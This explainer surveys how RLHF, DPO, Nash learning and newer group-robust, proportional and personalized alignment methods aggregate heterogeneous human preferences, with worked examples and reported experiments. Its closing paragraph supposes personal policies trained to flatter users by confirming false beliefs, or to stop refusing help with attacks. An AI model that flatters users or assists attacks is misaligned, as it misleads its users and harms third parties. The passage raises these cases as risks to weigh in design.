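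How far the wrong choice falls short, measured as a ratio of average utilities, depends on the utilities themselves. If the first group values A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 1, the average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, a ratio of 3.3. If the first group instead values A at 1 and B at 0.8, the averages are 0.60 and 0.88, a ratio of about 1.5. Both cases produce the same comparisons.

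Only errors that become rarer as preferences get stronger are useful in this way. Uniform flips are equally likely for strong and weak preferences, so they give no information about intensity. The argument also assumes that everyone has the same κ, because otherwise a careless annotator with strong preferences would look like a careful one with weak preferences.

### The best possible guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

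(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible responses. For large κ this is almost exactly κ/2.

The proof constructs a population in which every comparison splits evenly. When κ = 4.6, about 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. The minority chooses the special response 99% of the time and the majority 44%, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Any two of the other responses also split 50 to 50. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.105, about 2.3 times the 0.045 of any other. The comparisons don't distinguish the special response from the others, so a method can only guess which one it is, and with many responses it will nearly always guess wrong.

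The next table compares this limit with the highest possible distortion of reward-based tuning when the policy can move any distance from the reference policy. Such a policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count (its average win rate against alternatives in the data).

| κ | Mistakes when utilities differ by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for reward-based tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
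| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The upper bound is the square of the best possible guarantee, but the true worst case may be lower. Gölz and colleagues show that for large κ the worst case is at least about κ, which is twice the best possible guarantee. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as reward-based tuning.

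### Staying near the reference policy

The worst-case shortfall grows exponentially with κ when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. Suppose κ is 10 and there are three responses, A, B and C. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0.

B wins 0.0245% of its comparisons against C, and A wins 0.0223%, so the reward model ranks B above A if almost all the comparisons involve C. This ranking matters only when the policy cannot produce C, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and splits its responses evenly between A and B. A moderate limit on the KL divergence then allows any mix of A and B but prevents a move to C. Tuning moves the policy to B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, while A has an average utility of 0.1. The distortion is about 500, compared with a best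 possible guarantee of 5.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference policy produces. Many developers sample the compared responses from a model close to the reference policy, and it is an open question how bad reward-based tuning can be in that case.

The distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not drawn independently.

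### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, rather than to score each response, and then uses those predictions in a game between two policies. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer minus the probability that they prefer the other one. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing its own strategy. Because the game is symmetric, people prefer the equilibrium policy's answers at least half the time against every policy allowed in the game.

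In practice, Halpern and colleagues explain, developers approach the equilibrium through self-play, training a policy against opponents generated from its own earlier versions.

The equilibrium can be a mixture of responses. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single response beats both of the others, and the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

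The proof of the guarantee takes one inequality. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (κ/4) · u − (σ(κ) − ½) · v

Here u is a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy, and v is their utility for one from the best allowed policy. The choice curve is steepest where the utilities are equal, with slope κ/4, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is σ(κ) − ½. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most (κ/4) / (σ(κ) − ½) times the Nash policy's, and this factor equals the lower bound above. The argument holds for any limit on the KL divergence and any way of sampling pairs, as long as the data cover every pair.

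Nash learning has a better worst case than reward-based tuning, but it does not always give a better result. It would choose A in an example from the previous section, where the reward model ranked B first although A had a much higher average and beat each rival in 60% of comparisons. But in the example about summaries, the medium length narrowly beat both short and long despite having the lowest average, so without a KL limit Nash learning would always write medium summaries. With only two responses, it follows the majority, so it makes the same mistake as reward-based tuning when 60% slightly prefer A and κ is 20.

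In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) call Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based tuning because it optimizes against the strongest opponent, and they question whether that is the right aim. They also prove that the two methods give the same policy when the pairwise scores used in the game are exact differences between individual rewards, and nearly the same policy when the scores are close to such differences. The choice of method therefore matters most when a single ranking fits the pooled preferences poorly.

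### Losses on real preferences

A worst-case bound describes the least favourable possible population, and real populations may be very different. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) includes a theorem showing how agreement reduces the possible loss. Suppose people would get an average utility of 0.80 if each received their own favourite response, and the best single policy gives them 0.75. At κ = 4.6, Nash learning then gives at least 0.68, so its distortion is at most 1.10, compared with the worst-case bound of 2.34.

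Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, with everyone choosing the coffee they had rated higher. This makes κ infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. They then compared each policy with the best fixed policy for each of six overlapping groups, such as experts or people with children. For the group that lost most, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.27 when choices were simulated with κ = 4.

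These losses are small, but the experiment did not allow for much larger ones. A policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, and a KL limit kept every policy fairly close to this uniform policy.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and modeled each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features. In this model, RLHF on anonymous labels benefits each person as much, on average, as following a randomly drawn annotator's choice on each question. If people always choose what they prefer, RLHF can lose almost all the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

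That pattern did not generally arise in the four datasets, and choosing a decision-maker at random lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit. On kidneys and food, people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were, while on the other two subjects they also differed in what they preferred. But Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred the strength of each person's preferences from their choices, so someone who answered carelessly would appear to have weaker preferences.

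### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

The previous section gave two populations that no method could tell apart when people always choose what they prefer. The problem remains when people waver, even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model and κ is known.

Suppose κ is 1 and utilities are no longer limited. In one population, 80% of people have a utility gap of 0.41 in favour of A and choose A 60% of the time. The other 20% have a gap of 2.20 in favour of B and choose A 10% of the time. A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of comparisons, but B is better on average by about 0.1. In a second population, with A and B swapped for everyone, the comparisons still split 50 to 50, but A is better on average. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons is therefore wrong about at least one of the two populations.

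Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that the only exception is when the choice probability is linear in the utility gap. The average gap could then be calculated directly from the average choice, but this doesn't work for the sigmoid because it is curved.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a related problem that arises even with one annotator. If one policy gives the better response on the first prompt and another does on the second, these comparisons alone do not show which policy is better overall. The paper proves that data on how much people would pay for a better response can determine which is better. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so adding up these amounts across people would give the rich more influence.

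### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show that linking two labels from the same annotator is enough for an approximate correction, even if the developer does not know who the annotator is.

Let G be the population's average reward gap between A and B, and V the variance of that gap between people. Then

A's win rate ≈ σ(G) + ½ σ″(G) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid. DPO in effect uses only the first term. The second is negative when G is positive, so differences between people pull the win rate towards 50%, and DPO mistakes this for a smaller gap.

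Anonymous labels cannot reveal V, but linked labels can:

V ≈ ( P(one person chooses A twice) − P(A chosen)² ) / σ′(G)²

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. In an earlier example, half the population had a gap of 2.20 and half had a gap of 0. The average gap was 1.10, but the pooled win rate of 70% gave a fitted gap of 0.85. One person chooses A twice with probability (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, and 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04. Solving the two formulas together gives a gap of 1.13, much closer to the true average.

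Annotators do not have to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions that the same person answered, then use it to predict how that person would answer one question twice. The correction is only as accurate as this prediction. It also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type, and that gaps are fairly close to the average, because the formula approximates the sigmoid near G.

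In a small simulation with three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward, and the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average. A stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better.

### Learning only from agreement

With more information, a method can recover the best policy for the average exactly. Suppose one person of every type labels each pair, and the types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues use only the pairs on which all the types agree. If there are N types, the Bradley-Terry model gives

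P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the N gaps) = exp(N · G)

If the two types have gaps of 2.20 and 0, they agree on A 45% of the time and on B 5% of the time. The odds that they agree on A rather than B are 9 to 1, so G is (ln 9)/2, or 1.10, which is exactly the average of the two gaps. The training loss is the DPO loss with the policy's implied gap multiplied by N.

The drawback is that this discards much of the data. In the example, the two types disagree on half the pairs. With ten types who are all nearly indifferent, only about 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it trains the policy directly, depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the tuned and reference policies give them, and leads to the best policy for the average.

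The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO on anonymous labels ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and the new loss did so for 71.7%. But they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the harm from discarding data.

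A developer can use every label by fitting a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This requires knowing each annotator's type and training several models.

### The sign estimator

Another approach keeps comparisons anonymous but assumes more about the population. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's preferences are symmetric around the average, so for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. If responses A and B have equal averages, symmetry means that A wins exactly half of its comparisons with B. Raising A's average raises its win rate, so the response that wins more than half the time has the higher average.

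The estimator therefore maximizes the number of labels the reward function agrees with, regardless of how large the reward gaps are. In practice, Aouad and colleagues replace this count with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. The curve is a rescaled version of the sigmoid loss, which also tolerates uniform label flips. The usual loss fits the win rates as well as the order, which can distort the order when many responses share features.

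The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini read survey answers from real individuals and estimated how likely each was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a vector of feature weights to each simulated person and compared each method's result with the average of these vectors. The angle from the average was 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator. The standard method ranked about 12–13% of pairs differently from the average, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its symmetry assumption holds only roughly. But the results may not carry over to real people, because language models imitate them imperfectly.

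The sign estimator can still choose the wrong option when preferences are strongly asymmetric. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which 70% of people prefer an option by 1 and 30% oppose it by a much larger amount. The option wins just over half its comparisons, so the sign estimator would choose it too, however large the minority's loss. The estimator's proven error bound also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a typical estimate.

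### Response times and stated strength

How long a person takes to choose can also show how strong their preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for A or B builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred response. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches b, or B when it reaches −b. The drift rate v is the difference between the person's utilities for A and B. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model with κ = 2b. Stronger preferences also produce faster decisions.

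In the example with κ = 20, the pooled choices wrongly favour A. But the model predicts that people who strongly prefer B decide almost five times as fast, on average, as those who slightly prefer A. A method that uses response times can therefore detect that the minority cares more.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. They multiply this weight by +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B, and the average over people is an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap. One anonymous choice per person is enough. The threshold b must be the same for everyone, but the method can estimate it from the data. If utilities are weighted sums of known features, the distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

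They also tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate was about 4° from the average of the individuals' preferences, compared with 6–7° for the standard method. The improvement was small because the standard method was already close.

Language-model comparisons will be harder. Reading two long answers can take much longer than deciding between them, and an annotator who clicks without reading looks like someone with a very strong preference. Such clicks can especially distort the estimate of b, which relies on the fastest responses. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for differences in caution between people, but standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

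Developers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models an annotator who reports whether a preference is strong or weak, and notes that many preference datasets already contain such ratings. If "strong" meant a gap above 0.5, everyone who preferred B in the opening example would report a strong preference and everyone who preferred A a weak one. Most developers discard these ratings. Using them to estimate the average would require people to mean roughly the same thing by "strong".

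## Should tuning serve the average, the worst-served group or each person?

A policy that maximizes average reward can still give a minority nothing it wants. Some methods therefore use other objectives: the best result for the worst-served group, representation in proportion to support, improvement for every user, or a separate policy for each person.

Suppose that 80% of people value response A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.6, while the other 20% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and the KL penalty is too small to matter. Tuning for the average, for the worst-served group and for each person then leads to three different policies.

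| Target | Policy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best result for the worst-served group | Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Proportion to first choices | A 80%, B 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| No user worse off, judged from rankings alone | Unchanged | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| One policy per person | A or B, depending on the user | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

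Separate policies do best in this example, but only if the system can find out what each user wants. The table also depends on a unit of reward meaning the same to everyone, which comparisons cannot establish.

### Tuning for the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take their target from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. They apply it to groups:

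maximise over π:  lowest average reward of any group − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The method first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each, then tunes one policy:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
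3. Calculate the policy's average reward under each model, and find the group with the lowest.
4. Take a PPO step towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 3.

Steps 1 and 2 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models when some information is missing, in this case each annotator's group. Suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, and another gives them 40%, 60% and 70%. The products are 0.216 and 0.168, so the annotator joins the first model's group.

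The developer must know which comparisons came from the same person and must choose the number of groups, but doesn't need anyone's demographic details. New users don't need to provide any data, because everyone gets the same policy.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A policy tuned on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min policy could satisfy both groups by writing short, positive reviews, because the two preferences are compatible.

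A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and three datasets in which GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. By the fourth round, the algorithm had assigned all the simulated annotators to the correct group. The next table gives win rates against the untuned model, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over the three datasets.

| Training | Annotators in group A for each one in group B | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
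|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1 | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward | 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward | 2 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward | 6 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward | 10 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The single-reward policies served group B worse as its share of the data shrank. But the max-min policy seems to have learned from evenly divided annotators, so the fair comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on equal groups. The max-min policy scored 1.4 points higher than that policy for group A and 4.3 points higher for group B. The test had only 50 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance.

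Tuning for the worst-served group can leave the other groups much worse off. Their rewards don't affect updates until one of them becomes the lowest, and a group with 1% of the population counts as much as one with 50%.

### Giving more weight to groups with higher losses

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to DPO. Their method calculates the DPO loss on each group's comparisons and minimises the largest of these losses, without fitting separate reward models.

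Training only on the worst group at each step could make the policy swing between groups. The algorithm instead gives every group a weight and updates it gradually:

new weight of group g = old weight · exp(η · loss of group g) / (sum of the same products over all groups)

Here η is the step size. Suppose η is 1 and two groups each have a weight of 0.5, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.5 · e^0.4 = 0.746 and 0.5 · e^0.9 = 1.230. Dividing each by their sum, 1.976, gives new weights of 0.38 and 0.62. The group with the higher loss therefore has about 1.6 times as much influence as the other on the next policy update.

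If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73 after a second update, and below 0.01 and above 0.99 after ten. In practice, the extra weight should lower the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal. The full algorithm draws one comparison at a time, updates only the weight of the group it came from, and scales the loss so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

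Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest achievable loss for the worst-served group when the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only a language model's last layer. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

A 2024 study tested a group-robust method on Gemma-2B, a small language model, with opinion data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each survey question, the chosen response was a country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. The study used the squared loss from identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO. Compared with ordinary identity preference optimization, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and the countries' losses were closer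 together.

But each prompt included the group, so the policy could learn a different answer for each country. The test therefore shows that the method can balance how well a policy learns several sets of answers, but not that it can find a good compromise between them. The method also requires knowing every annotator's group during training and every user's group afterwards. It serves people who disagree with their country's most common answer less well, because the training data leave out their answers.

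The method can also give a group more weight merely because some of its labels are wrong. Suppose a policy already fits two groups as well as possible, and both choose their preferred response 90% of the time. If 20% of the second group's labels are flipped, its lowest possible loss is 0.57, compared with 0.33 for the first group. After ten updates with η = 1, the second group would have 92% of the weight, although extra training could not serve it any better. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would solve this, but that value depends on the unknown flip rate.

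Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty. They also warn that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances that group's performance against the average.

### Comparisons do not determine the minimum

Shirali and colleagues object that the lowest reward across types of people is not a well-defined target, because comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards.

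In the opening example, the max-min policy always gives C. Adding 1 to all the majority's rewards makes them 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.6 for C. The majority would make the same choices, but the max-min policy would always give B, which has a reward of 1 for both groups. Adding 1 to the minority's rewards instead would make it always give A. The loss used to fit the reward models in MaxMin-RLHF does not set these constants, so which group counts as worst-served may depend on details of training.

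An average avoids this problem because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes every response's average by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This rules out the minimum and Nash social welfare, which is the product of people's rewards.

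Defenders of tuning for the worst-served group can instead measure each group's gain over the reference policy, or its shortfall from its favourite response, since the unknown constant in each group's reward cancels in both. But these measures can lead to different policies, so someone has to decide which baseline is fair. Suppose one group values A at 4 and B at 0, another values A at 0 and B at 1, and the reference policy splits evenly between them. Maximising the smallest gain leaves the policy at 50% A, because any change makes one group worse off. Minimising the largest shortfall moves it to 80% A.

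Developers can also set a common zero point for rewards, for example by asking each person whether a response is acceptable, but they must then assume that "acceptable" means the same to everyone. Group-robust preference optimization avoids the unknown constants because its loss uses only differences between rewards. However, it equalises how well the policy predicts each group's choices rather than how well off the groups are.

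Another option is to keep a weighted sum and give disadvantaged groups more weight. In the opening example, C becomes the best response if the minority's weight rises from 20% to between 40% and 60%. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may have reasons to do this. Information about who is disadvantaged must come from elsewhere, because the comparisons don't contain it.

### Choosing whom to ask

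A developer can also favour poorly served people when collecting data. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a project in which a language model predicts most people's choices from their profiles and a limited budget pays for some real answers. They score each person's data from 0 to 1, as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. This score has a fixed zero, so the objection about unknown constants does not apply. However, it measures how accurately the data record a person's preferences, not how well the policy serves that person.

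The method repeatedly buys the answer with the greatest estimated benefit. A small improvement in a person's score counts in proportion to

(score + 0.5)^(c − 1)

With c = 1, the same improvement counts equally for everyone, and the method maximises the average score. As c falls, the method gives more priority to people with low scores and eventually maximises the lowest score. At c = −5, the value the researchers used, an improvement for someone with a score of 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9. The developer can also give extra weight to a chosen group.

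Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the plain average can leave one group with very inaccurate labels, even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, they replaced 20% of the model-generated labels with correct ones. This closed 75–86% of the gap in preference prediction between a policy trained only on model-generated labels and one trained only on correct labels.

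The test used simulated people with synthetic preferences, so it does not show how the method would handle real annotators' mistakes. New users need to supply only a profile. The method asks fewer questions of people whose choices the language model already predicts well, which does them little harm unless the model is wrong about them.

### Representation in proportion to support

If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, a model tuned without a KL penalty gives A every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the probability of a response should instead be about equal to the share of people who rank it first.

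With two responses, the recorded shares give the answer directly. With three or more, pairwise win rates no longer determine how many people rank each response first, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone whose first choice is A picks it over any rival, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and set

probability of response i = u_i / (sum of u over all responses)

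In the opening example, A wins at least 80% of its comparisons with any rival. B wins 20% against both A and C, and C wins 20% against A. The limits of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.2, so the policy returns A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. The true shares of people who rank A, B and C first are 80%, 20% and 0%. Every response gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true share, but the policy sometimes returns C even though nobody ranks it first.

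The method works with anonymous comparisons and needs nothing from new users, but it assumes that each choice reflects a firm ranking. If 20% of the labels were flipped, the method would treat the wrong labels as support for the less popular responses. The limits would become 68%, 32% and 32%, and A's probability would fall to 52%.

Proportional representation also conflicts with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose a response that beats every rival by majority vote and also guarantee every response some fraction of its proportional share. Their method therefore has a setting that shifts it gradually from proportional representation to majority rule.

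In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy picked each film with a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who ranked it first. People preferred its picks to random ones 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward-based tuning and 77% for Nash learning. However, both of those methods gave some people's first choices zero probability.

A test with a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated preferences about colours showed a similar trade-off. The proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the untuned model, while DPO won 86%. The worst-represented colour received 9% of its share under the proportional version and almost nothing under DPO. Two other tests shared one set of ordinary instructions, with simulated groups that differed over expertise in one test and style in the other. DPO's win rate was less than one percentage point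 higher in both, and the proportional version represented the worst-served preference slightly better on expertise and moderately better on style.

A proportional policy often gives people a response that suits someone else. In the opening example, even an exactly proportional policy gives minority members their first choice only 20% of the time. It also never gives C, which everyone finds fairly good, because it is based only on first choices.

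### Improvement for every user

In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) aim to leave every user at least as well off as under the starting policy. They assume they know how each person ranks the outputs, but not how much more the person values one than another. A new policy stochastically dominates the starting policy for a person if its average reward is at least as high under every set of rewards that fits that person's ranking.

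Training leaves no one worse off if it moves probability from one output to another only when every person ranks the second output at least as high. Suppose one person ranks four outputs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Training can move probability from C or D to A or B, because both people prefer A and B to C and D. It cannot move probability between A and B, because they disagree about which is better. A policy that starts at 25% each can therefore end at 50% A and 50% B, which is better for both people.

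In the opening example, no such move is possible because the majority and minority rank the responses in opposite orders. But always giving C would raise both groups' rewards from 0.53 to 0.60. The rankings alone do not show this, since someone who ranks C second might value it barely more than their last choice. The guarantee can therefore rule out changes that everyone would welcome.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that moves across a flat surface to a goal. Two simulated users wanted short paths, but only one also wanted the robot to avoid certain areas. The next table gives the change in each user's reward, in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. The last two columns come from pairing 100 new paths with 100 old ones and show how many pairs could favour the new path.

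| Method | Change for user 1 | Change for user 2 | Pairs better for user 1 | Pairs better for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination of the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only stochastic dominance helped both users, but user 1 gained about a third as much as with self-play. With more people, unanimous agreement becomes rarer, and one mistaken ranking can block a change that everyone wants. The target also protects people whom the starting policy already serves well, which limits improvement for those it serves badly. Each person must rank the same set of outputs, and the guarantee does not cover new users unless their rankings match those of someone in the data.

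### Why rankings of three reveal more than choices between two

To tune several policies, a developer must find out which kinds of preferences exist in the population. Anonymous choices between two outputs cannot show this in general. Consider two populations with two equally common types of people:

| Population | One half's ranking | Other half's ranking | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
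| Y | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both populations, people split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses. Even an unlimited number of anonymous pairwise choices therefore can't distinguish the populations, although B is nobody's first choice in X and the first choice of half the people in Y. The proportional method would give each response a third of the time in both.

If each person instead ranks all three responses, the difference is obvious. Three responses can appear in six orders, so describing the population takes five independent shares. Pairwise choices give only three win rates, one for each pair, whereas rankings give all the shares directly. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that identifying the distribution of hidden types requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

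Linking several choices to the same annotator can show how that person ranks the options. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has in effect ranked all three, if their preferences are consistent. Distinguishing lasting preferences from wavering answers still requires repeating questions or modeling how people make mistakes.

### Separate rewards for different types of people

The expectation-maximisation step in MaxMin-RLHF also lets a developer tune a separate policy for each group, instead of one policy to maximise the lowest group reward. The developer then assigns each new user to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. Shirali and colleagues note that a version for DPO, which learns the groups and their policies together, is complex and lacks guarantees.

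The more similar the groups are, the more choices a new user must make before they can be reliably assigned to one. Suppose one group chooses A-like responses 80% of the time and another chooses them 20% of the time. Assigning a user by the majority of their choices would be wrong 20% of the time after one choice, 6% after five and 0.4% after fifteen. Questions on which the groups agree would not help. People whose tastes fall between the groups get a policy that doesn't suit them well, and each extra group requires another model to train and store.

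Expert routing looks similar but serves a different purpose. The method of Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, gives a reward model four components, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets:

reward = sum over experts of (router's weight × expert's reward)

The router's input is the robot's behaviour, so the method needs no annotator identities and no data from new users. However, it produces one blended reward rather than a personal one, so two users who disagree about the same clip get the same reward for it.

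On six walking and running tasks labelled by 100 crowd workers, policies trained using a model with four experts scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 when the same model had one expert. With a further 30% of labels flipped, the four-expert version kept 88% of its original score and the one-expert version kept 74%. The benefit was smaller on robot-arm tasks, where the average success rate was 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one, and the one-expert version did better at opening a door.

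Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to experts learning different annotators' criteria. But they measured performance on the tasks' own goals, so the results show that the method is robust to conflicting labels, not whether each annotator got what they wanted. An annotator who valued something the task score leaves out could be poorly served without affecting the result.

### User profiles from anonymous crowds

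Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, describe each user with a few numbers instead of assigning them to a group. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each clip of behaviour into a list of numbers, its features.
2. For each comparison in the crowd data, the method subtracts the losing clip's features from the winning clip's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
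3. A new user compares some clips. Each direction, and its opposite, gets a weight based on how well it predicts the answers.
4. The weighted directions define a personal reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

The weight of a direction is proportional to exp(average log-probability of the user's answers). If the only two directions are opposites with averages of −0.4 and −1.0, their weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Because the formula uses an average, more answers make the weights more reliable but not more extreme.

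This method does not work out how many people hold each view, which anonymous choices cannot reveal. Reversing a label only reverses the direction of a feature difference, and principal component analysis treats opposite directions alike except when it subtracts the overall average. Without annotator identities, the method also trains its neural network without using the labels. The crowd data therefore mainly show how the clips vary, and the method learns what the new user wants from that person's own answers.

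The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, using simulated users who each had one favourite goal. In a simulated kitchen, users wanted the robot to do different tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The next table compares a single reward for everyone to personal rewards learned with and without annotator identities. Accuracy is the share of a user's held-out choices that the reward predicts correctly, and success is how often the policy completed the user's favourite task.

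| Possible tasks | Accuracy, single reward | Accuracy, no identities | Accuracy, identities | Success, single reward | Success, no identities | Success, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 83% | 84% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 72% | 78% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

Without identities, the method predicted users' choices well but rarely produced a policy that did what they wanted. With three possible tasks, removing identities barely changed accuracy but reduced the success rate from 80% to 24%. Predicting choices between recorded clips is evidently not enough to guide a policy through a long task. With four tasks, variational preference learning, an earlier method that requires identities, succeeded 10% of the time, twice as often as this method did without them.

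On an easier task, reaching one of four points, the method also worked for users whose goal was missing from the crowd data. After 30 answers from such a user, the anonymous version predicted 94% of their other choices, compared with 42% for variational preference learning. Real users may have more complicated wishes than a single goal, and the method would work poorly for someone who cares about a feature outside the learned directions. It must also train a new policy for each user, which would take a lot of computation with a large language model.

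### One shared policy or many?

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single shared policy may be better when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A person who likes being agreed with could train a personal policy to confirm their false beliefs. Another person could train theirs to stop refusing to help with an attack, and the victims would have no say because they gave no comparisons. A shared policy is also the only option when the system knows nothing about the user.

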